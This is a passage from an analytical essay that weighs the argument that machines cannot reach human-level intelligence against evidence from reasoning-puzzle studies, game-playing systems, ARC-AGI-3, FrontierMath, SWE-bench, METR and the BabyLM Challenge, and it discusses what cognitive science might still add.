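Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that machines fail on unfamiliar problems. It tests reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models tested include versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

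Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

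Ordinary language models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Including a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions hardly helped.

The most relevant result for Landgrebe and Smith is that Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but failed at the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the larger river crossings were rare in the training data because the web contains few examples of them.

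Critics soon found problems with the tests. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored these cases as failures. He also noted that long solutions exceed the models' output limits, and reported that models could write a short program that generates all the moves for 15 discs. Lawsen wrote his reply partly as a joke, with Claude listed as an author, and later acknowledged mistakes in it. He was right about the unsolvable puzzles, but that doesn't explain why models failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Output limits also don't explain the failures at ten discs, because that solution takes about 10,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens a move, and Claude could write 64,000.

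Accumulating errors are a more likely explanation for much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time would solve the five-disc puzzle in about 86 per cent of attempts, but the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, in fewer than 1 per cent. Most people would probably also make a mistake if they had to write out that many moves without a board.

In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles, with mixed results. Reasoning models still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. But when the river crossings were solvable, the models easily handled more than 100 pairs. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because crossings of that size need a boat for at least four people, and repeating a short cycle of trips then works for any number of pairs.

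In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each call to a small language model chose only the next move, and voting among repeated calls removed the mistakes. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task, so the system did not discover how to solve the puzzle. Still, the result shows that the collapse was not a fixed limit on what a system built from language models can do.

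These puzzles also have little to do with non-ergodicity. Their rules never change, and a few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi, so they are logic systems in Landgrebe and Smith's own sense. The failures are evidence that training can miss simple rules in unfamiliar cases, not that human behaviour has no rules to learn.

### What the view predicts

*Why machines will still not rule the world* predicts that machines will fail if researchers keep renewing their tests with non-ergodic data withheld from training and prevent developers from optimising for those tests. It claims they will fail because they cannot cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material.

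Taken literally, this prediction is already false. There are about 10¹⁶ pairs of eight-digit numbers, far more than any training data contain, yet a language model trained on written-out calculations added such numbers almost perfectly. The prediction must therefore concern new kinds of problem rather than new sequences of tokens. If so, trained systems should do much worse than people whenever a test requires something their training data did not prepare them for. Their scores may rise as a test becomes familiar, but the gap should be large again on each new kind of test. If Landgrebe and Smith are wrong, the gap on new tests should shrink as systems improve, and eventually disappear.

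Such a prediction is testable only if researchers decide beforehand what counts as new. Otherwise a defender could explain every success by saying that something similar must have been in the training data. People would have to take the same tests, because a problem that they also fail can't measure human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed or leaked benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models have made modest progress on tests designed to prevent leaks. If trained systems kept doing worse than people on new kinds of problem, that would support their view of those systems, but it would not show that no future machine will match people. If a system matched people on one new kind of problem after another, premise 3 would no longer be persuasive, because training would have produced a model adequate for those tasks.

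## What has been built without a model of cognition

Neither impossibility argument settles whether machine learning can reach human level, so the answer depends largely on what engineers have built. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods exploiting growing computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge, and by a large margin.

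Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding success), describes the same sequence in one field after another. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses far more computation for search (trying many possibilities) and learning. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, but it grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

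He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so builders should supply only methods that let a machine discover those contents itself. If he is right, writing a mechanistic model of cognition by hand is both unnecessary and a poor plan.

The essay gives no figures, and it does not distinguish knowledge of a subject from a theory of how people think about it. "An exposed king is dangerous" is a fact about chess, while a model of cognition would have to explain how a grandmaster finds a move. Most of the programs that lost out contained the first kind of knowledge.

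### Chess

A few people did try to copy how human chess players think. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an engineer, spent years on Pioneer, a program meant to consider only the few lines of play that a master would. It never played chess at a competitive level.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no theory of how Kasparov thought. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but it also had plenty of human chess knowledge. Slides about the machine from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, list among its aims the inclusion of every evaluation term found in chess books. Sutton is therefore only half right to count the victory as a win for search over human understanding.

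Stockfish and AlphaZero offered a cleaner comparison twenty years later. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, judged a position by adding up weighted features that experts had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program given only the rules, which replaced these features with a network that started from random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses these outputs to explore the more promising lines, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, and gradient descent brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search and its estimates closer to the actual results. The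 improved network makes the search stronger, which provides better training data.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the training games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Critics complained that the match conditions, such as a fixed minute per move, handicapped Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match under tournament time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

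Stockfish's developers then made the same change. In August 2020 they added a small neural network, but they kept the expert-made evaluation alongside it for three years in case its concepts could still improve the network or the search. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, those improvements "did not materialize", and the developers deleted the old code, which was about a quarter of the program. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the new one. At that gap, Stockfish with the old evaluation would be expected to score about 19 per cent in games against Stockfish with the new one.

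The expert knowledge built into Stockfish did help train the neural network that replaced it, though. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network learned from evaluations of millions of positions, which at first came from Stockfish itself and drew on its expert-made features. The search around the network still contains many rules that programmers wrote and tuned.

### Go

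Hand-made knowledge never got as far in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the game was too subtle for anyone to find successful heuristics, and before 2015 the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, instead learned first from thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals, and then from games against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

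Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
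|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

The score of 100–0 exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, each of two changes to the network's design added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method, though its training began with human games and it used some handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11.

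Silver and his co-authors also trained a network of the same design only to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day. A builder who wants only performance can therefore end up with a weaker system by training it to imitate people.

AlphaGo Zero started with some built-in knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list as the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped like the board's grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. None of this is knowledge about how people play. AlphaZero later did not use the rotations and reflections and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

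Programs of this kind also have weaknesses that their ratings don't reflect. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a freely available program that learned in much the same way. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly because KataGo failed to detect danger to large ring-shaped groups of stones, an error that a good human player would avoid. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15.

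### Speech, vision and language

Sutton's account of speech recognition is less accurate. In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded several systems for understanding sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Hearsay-II was the closest to a theory of the mind. Its separate modules for syllables, words and phrases posted guesses on a shared "blackboard" and revised them in light of each other's guesses. Its rival Harpy combined every permitted sentence and pronunciation in one large network of states and searched for the path that best matched the sound. According to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review, Harpy understood 95 per cent of the test sentences and Hearsay-II about 90 per cent.

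That is a narrow win, and Harpy's network contained pronunciations and grammar that people had written by hand. Sutton also says that the winning methods did much more computation, but Harpy needed only about a third as much as Hearsay-II. The later history fits his lesson better. Statistical systems that estimated their parameters from recordings took over the field in the 1980s, and neural networks then replaced large parts of them. In 2011, Frank Seide and colleagues used a deep network to match sounds to states, which cut the share of wrong words in telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Microsoft reported 5.8 per cent in 2016, against 5.9 per cent for a professional transcriber, though IBM soon found that more careful transcribers got only 5.1 per cent of words wrong. One piece of knowledge about people has survived these changes. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser,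 still receives sound on the mel scale, which psychologists derived in the 1930s from people's judgements of pitch.

Vision is the clearest example of a theory of human processing that engineers tried and gave up. Marr proposed that people first detect edges and eventually describe objects as arrangements of simple solids called generalised cones. Sutton lists edges and solids of this kind among the ideas that have been discarded. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the winning convolutional network's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features.

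Researchers long expected that programs would need explicit grammar and stores of common-sense facts to handle language. In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common-sense knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a program must work out what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. The best entry in a 2016 contest answered 58 per cent of the 60 questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent expected from guessing. By 2019, a language model had reached 90 per cent on the standard set of 273 questions. Its builders had not given it a theory of pronouns or physical objects, but they had trained it further on tens of thousands of similar sentences that people had written for the purpose.

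### Human data and theories of the mind

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) objects to sentences like those. She accepts that older language technology fits Sutton's lesson, and quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. But she denies that large language models succeed by doing without human knowledge. Sutton wrote about the knowledge that researchers build into a program, not the knowledge in the training data, which for language only people can supply.

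Rogers thinks the comparison with games is misleading. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, in whatever part of the game it needs practice, and the rules score every one correctly. But a person has to write a text, and its quality depends on what that person was trying to achieve. Developers also choose training data to raise scores on particular tests. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers common patterns, but nobody knows which rare ones are missing. She doesn't think machine-written text solves the problem, because it can teach a model the form of a summary, but the facts still have to come from people. Sutton himself said in September 2025 that language models are partly a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and wondered whether systems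 that learn from experience would replace them.

This is a good objection to the slogan that computation is all anyone needs, but a much weaker one to the claim that machines can reach human level without a mechanistic model of cognition. A million translated sentences record what translators produced without describing the representations and operations they used, and a builder can collect the sentences without having any opinion about those processes. Even worked solutions record only what people wrote down, so using them does not amount to having a model of cognition.

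Human data has limits that a theory might not have. It covers only what people have recorded, and a system that only imitates it is unlikely to exceed its sources. Rewards can take a model further when a program can check its answers, as they did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Rogers's point holds best when the target is a fact about people, such as what a phrase now means to teenagers, because a model can't learn that through self-play.

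### ARC-AGI-3

Chess and Go are narrow, and the claim concerns performance across the tasks people can do. One way to test for that breadth is to give systems tasks they have never met, as the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs its tests to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions or goal and has to work out, by playing, what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and allowed only ideas that psychologists attribute to very young children, such as that objects persist. Even a system built without cognitive science is therefore measured by a test that draws on it.

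The score measures how efficiently a system learns. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the system takes a, the system scores (h/a)². A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. A total of 62.7 per cent could mean that a system completed every level with about 26 per cent more actions than people need, or that it matched people on most levels and failed the rest.

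The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The results from 2026 depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. The hidden games in the table are harder than the public ones.

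| Month | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Hidden | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | With OpenAI's memory settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Hidden | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Hidden | 99.9% |

In the official July runs, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record of a game grew long. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now reports both conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes, which makes it the right basis for comparing models. The Provider Adapter lets a model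 use the memory features its developer designed for it. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning-effort setting, so most of the 37 points it missed on the Standard harness had to do with memory.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with an earlier 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses. Comparable scores rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in about six months, which is still an enormous gain. For a comparison with people, however, the 99.9 per cent figure is arguably fairer, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. It was also much more expensive than a person. The run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about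 $342 each, while testers received roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one solved.

A general memory feature also differs from a harness written for particular games. The foundation tested one such harness with Claude Opus 4.6. The score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another, for which the harness gave no useful strategy. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the people who wrote the harness.

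Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fall far behind people again whenever the problems are of a new kind. On these tests, the prediction has partly come true so far. Language models did poorly on the foundation's first test, from 2019, for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024. On the second test, o3 scored only 3.0 per cent in May 2025, which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as no better than noise. On the third, scores fell back below 1 per cent. But machines closed that gap within six months, on hidden games that the designers had deliberately made unlike the public ones. The foundation does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. A fourth test would show whether machines fall behind again, and how far.

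### Mathematics, software and research

Progress has been as fast in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In June 2026 Epoch revised the test to address errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, because of which a model could lose marks for a right answer. The revision left 43 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. In September 2026 Epoch credited Astra with 97.6 per cent on the tier, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98.

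A developer's access to test problems can also cast doubt on its results. Rogers recalls that OpenAI reported an earlier FrontierMath result after gaining exclusive access to the problems, and that the test's creators had not disclosed this access. Even a developer that never trains on such problems can use them to choose similar training data.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair 500 real bugs in published software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI's audit of the test, published in February 2026, examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the checks rejected correct repairs in at least 59.4 per cent of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole test, so a programmer who repaired every bug correctly could have scored as little as 84 per cent. The audit also found that leading models had seen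 some of the problems during training. High scores may therefore reflect memory, since a model that remembers the published repair can pass checks that an equally good new repair would fail.

The foundation suspects that its first two tests are contaminated. Both represent colours by numbers, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number even though nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for or which test it was taking. Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents contamination, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them.

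The evaluation organisation METR tests models on tasks that are closer to work, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's table of January 2026, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers longer estimates unreliable because its collection contains too few tasks of that length.

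Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. If a project needs five tasks to succeed and each has a 50 per cent chance, the project will succeed about 3 per cent of the time, unless someone catches and repairs the failures. An employer would care more about the horizon for 80 per cent success. When METR first measured GPT-5, in August 2025, that horizon was only about 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success.

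Results are weaker where nobody can write the checks in advance. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample and both models are older than Astra, but the experiment tested deciding what is worth doing and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which most benchmarks leave out.

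### Two readings of the record

On one reading, these systems are approaching human level in general. A few years ago people could name many intellectual tasks that no trained network could do. Networks of broadly similar design now do a large share of them, and test designers find it increasingly hard to write a short test that people pass and machines fail. Nobody gave these systems a mechanistic model of cognition. At most, they contain components inspired by the study of brains or perception. The record therefore refutes the view that tasks require such a model just because they are intellectually demanding.

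On the other reading, the systems have become good at whatever people can test. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether their answers are right. Games, proofs and programs meet the second condition, but much of people's work, such as bringing up a difficult subject with a colleague or choosing a research question, does not. Benchmarks share this bias because a task without a checkable answer makes a poor benchmark. Systems could therefore keep achieving high scores without showing much about the rest of human ability.

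The second reading is too strong if it means that systems learn nothing without exact checks. Language models have learned to write competent letters and summaries from many human examples, although no exact check exists for either. The reading is more plausible for tasks that lack both checks and plentiful examples. If systems are approaching human level in general, their results on open-ended work should follow their results on checkable work after some delay. If they succeed only at what people can test, the gap between the two kinds of work should persist however high the test scores rise. Researchers could test which reading is right by repeating experiments like that of Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models, on many more papers, with judges who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work.

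## What a model of cognition could still add

Engineers have got very far without a mechanistic model of cognition, but they might have got further with one, or reached the same point with less data. Several researchers argued this in 2017 and 2018, when neural networks could recognise objects and help win at Go but could not hold a sensible conversation. They described what they thought was missing in enough detail to compare with what happened later.

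### Functions and models

In 2018, Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, contrasted two approaches to AI. One fits a function to examples, as neural networks do. The other represents knowledge about the world explicitly, in logic or probabilities, and draws conclusions from it. Darwiche wanted researchers to combine the two approaches, and worried that the success of function fitting was leading people to neglect explicit models.

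In one of Darwiche's examples, blowing air into a balloon raises a lever that rests on top of it. With enough measurements, an engineer can fit a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. But the function can't predict the height if someone pinches the balloon, because pinching is not one of its inputs. The engineer could add pinching as an input, then leaks, then the temperature, but the function would grow with each addition. Darwiche took another example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A list of left and right turns gets a driver to the destination only if every road on the route is open, but a map also lets the driver work out a detour.

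Darwiche also thought that some recent successes owed a lot to lower standards. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfection, but someone reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist. He also recalled that in the 1980s, programs made of experts' rules seemed unstoppable until researchers found how few problems suited them.

If these arguments are right, a machine needs a model of the world, which is different from a model of the mind. A builder can program a map into a navigation system without knowing how drivers think. Darwiche's proposal requires a model of cognition only if the system that reasons with the world model has to copy human reasoning.

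Darwiche left open how far fitted functions could go. AlphaGo combined neural networks with search, and he noted that no network alone could compete with it. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind gave a fairly clear answer for chess with a network of 270 million parameters that chose its moves without search. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. A compact function can therefore play strong chess, but the network learned from about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a program that searches through the consequences of moves. Language models that write out a chain of thought have blurred Darwiche's distinction further, because they apply a fitted function repeatedly to reason in steps.

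### Three levels of causal question

Pearl gives a more precise reason for wanting models. He sorts causal questions into three levels: association (what one observation indicates about another), intervention (what would happen if someone acted), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently). Data about one level are generally not enough to answer questions at the next.

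Suppose that a survey of 100 people finds the following.

| | Sleep badly | Sleep well |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee | 40 | 10 |
| Don't drink coffee | 10 | 40 |

In a hypothetical survey, 80 per cent of coffee drinkers sleep badly, compared with 20 per cent of other people. One explanation is that half of all people drink coffee for unrelated reasons, and coffee raises their risk of bad sleep from 20 to 80 per cent. Another is that half of all people sleep badly for unrelated reasons, and 80 per cent of them drink coffee to stay awake, compared with 20 per cent of good sleepers. Both explanations predict the same survey results, however many people are surveyed, so neither a larger survey nor a larger network could show which is right. But they predict different results if everyone gave up coffee: 20 per cent would sleep badly if coffee is the cause, and 50 per cent if it is the effect.

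An experiment can decide between them. Suppose researchers give coffee to a random half of some volunteers, and again 80 per cent of those with coffee and 20 per cent of those without it sleep badly. Coffee then caused the difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether Ann, who got coffee and slept badly, would have slept well without it. If coffee never improves anyone's sleep, 20 per cent of people sleep badly either way and 60 per cent do so only because of coffee, so the chance that coffee caused Ann's bad night is 60/80, or 75 per cent. If coffee instead ruins the sleep of 80 per cent of people and improves that of the other 20 per cent, it certainly caused her bad night. The results fit both possibilities and everything in between. Narrowing the range takes some knowledge of how coffee works.

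A network trained on text might still learn about causes. Pearl's limit on drawing causal conclusions from observation applies to data about what occurred together, but a lot of text records interventions. Examples include reports of experiments, repair manuals and complaints about what went wrong after somebody changed a setting. Some texts also explain mechanisms, such as how coffee works. A system that can act can also do its own experiments.

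Andrew Lampinen, the Google DeepMind researcher who wrote *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, tested this idea with colleagues in 2023. They trained a network to imitate an expert who first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the answer to reach a goal. On new problems, the network ran its own experiments and used causal links that had never occurred in its training. Lampinen adds in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that such success depended crucially on the variety of causal structures in training, and that explanations in ordinary language could improve the results.

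Pearl may still be right that a system needs a causal model. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, for a class of decision problems, any agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. But the theorem is about what a successful agent has learned, so it gives no reason to write the model by hand.

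### Knowledge that infants have

In 2017, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made proposals that come much closer to a model of cognition. They wanted machines to learn and think as people do, and listed ingredients from developmental psychology, including intuitive physics (expecting objects to persist and to move in continuous paths), intuitive psychology (treating people as agents with goals and beliefs), compositionality (building new ideas out of familiar parts) and learning to learn (using earlier tasks to learn new ones faster). They left open whether a machine should start with these or acquire them.

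Their favourite example was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing network trained on it for the equivalent of 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester who had practised for two hours. Later systems closed much of this gap without any built-in psychology. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their system, EfficientZero, beat the testers' score in the median game of a set of 26 after two hours of play on each. It did so by learning a model of each game and using it to search for good moves, which is close to what Darwiche had asked for. But it still scored far below the human testers on *Frostbite*.

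In 2015, Lake and two colleagues built a program that treats a handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes, as a person drawing it might. After seeing a single example of each new character, it picked the matching one out of 20 with an error rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent or more for the neural networks they tested. This is good evidence that a partial model of cognition can replace a lot of data. But the researchers had to write the program's theory of drawing themselves, and nobody has used the same approach to build a system that can also hold a conversation or write software.

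The evidence on intuitive physics is mixed. In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on 28 hours of simple animated scenes, and its prediction error rose when an object did something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. The network received each scene already divided into objects, and versions without that division failed. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained a network with no built-in notion of an object to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. It told possible from impossible events 98 per cent of the time on one standard test. But on a harder set of scenes that Meta published a few months later, most of the models tested did no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect. Training can evidently produce some of what infants know, but in 2025 it was still easy to find scenes on which the models failed.

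### Compositionality, from SCAN to its sequel

Researchers have tested compositionality the most carefully. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "dax and then sing". Lake and Marco Baroni checked in 2018 whether neural networks do the same. They invented SCAN, a small language of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", each paired with a correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks on some commands and tested the networks on the rest.

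| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All those that need long action sequences | 20.8% |
| All those that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks were trained on "jump" by itself and on thousands of combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice". They still got "jump twice" and other combinations containing "jump" wrong almost every time. The networks could represent the right function, but a function that treats "jump" as a special case fits the training commands equally well, and the networks lacked an inductive bias that favoured the right one.

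In 2023, Lake and Baroni supplied that bias through training. They trained an ordinary transformer, with no special parts for handling grammar, on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own made-up language. In one language "dax" might mean a red circle and in the next a blue one, so the network had to work out from a few examples what each word contributed and then combine the words in new ways. They tested the network and 25 people on a language of this kind that the network had not seen. The people answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly and the network about 82 per cent, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistake. A network given similar training on SCAN, with word meanings that kept changing, made almost no errors on "jump".

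Lake and Baroni supplied the collection of tasks. Every language in it followed compositional rules, and some of the training answers contained typical human errors, at about the rate people made them. So they used a theory of what people do, which belongs to Marr's computational level. They did not supply the steps by which the network finds a word's meaning and applies it. The network learned those steps in training, whereas a mechanistic model would have had to specify them.

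The network still failed on every command that required a longer sequence of actions than any in its training. Large language models can solve such commands when a person supplies the strategy. Denny Zhou and colleagues reported in 2022 that a version of GPT-3 solved 99.7 per cent of SCAN's long commands after being given a page of text with 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. With ordinary worked examples, it solved about 16 per cent.

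Lampinen suspects that small artificial tests exaggerate the problem. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, he describes a study led by Felix Hill in which simulated agents learned simple instructions and were then tested on new combinations of familiar words. Agents trained in an interactive three-dimensional world got every new combination right, while those trained on still images did much worse on the same combinations. In another study he cites, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a language model's training text. The model still learned to accept it by generalising from related phrases, and did so better when those phrases were more varied. Rich data can therefore produce some of the generalisation that Lake and his colleagues expected from built-in structure. Lampinen admits, though, that he has seen little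 evidence from controlled experiments that a simulated body improves a language model's performance on language alone.

### How many words a learner needs

A child can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) equates 100 million words with roughly what a person encounters in the first 13 years of life. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which a person would take about 130,000 years to encounter at that rate.

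Language models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than to learn about the world. The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. One of its main tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence, such as "The cats annoy Tim", a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, such as "The cats annoys Tim". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On basic knowledge of the world, the entries scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and they scored below people on tests of language understanding.

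The smaller category is harder, since 10 million words correspond to about 16 months of a child's experience. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists ten of the leading public entries as of 8 September 2026, including two by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, who wrote the paper. The ten entries were 67 to 73 per cent accurate on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50, and 36 to 41 per cent accurate on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5. An automated research system developed the top entry, largely by experimenting with how to rephrase the training text and which words to hide from the model.

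Ideas taken from child development have not done very well in the competition. The most popular is to present simple text before complex text, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network's design or training objective worked better. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best text-only entries. A model can also score well without being childlike. The challenge now also checks whether the same words are hard for models and human readers, and whether models learn words in the same order as children. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that neither its models nor the baselines did well on such measures.

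The limit on words also makes the models look better than they are. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that a model may be trained on its 100 million words ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The training text is also often unlike what children hear. Only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's training data was speech addressed to children, and the 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller category used none. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on realistic data generally remain below human level in syntax.

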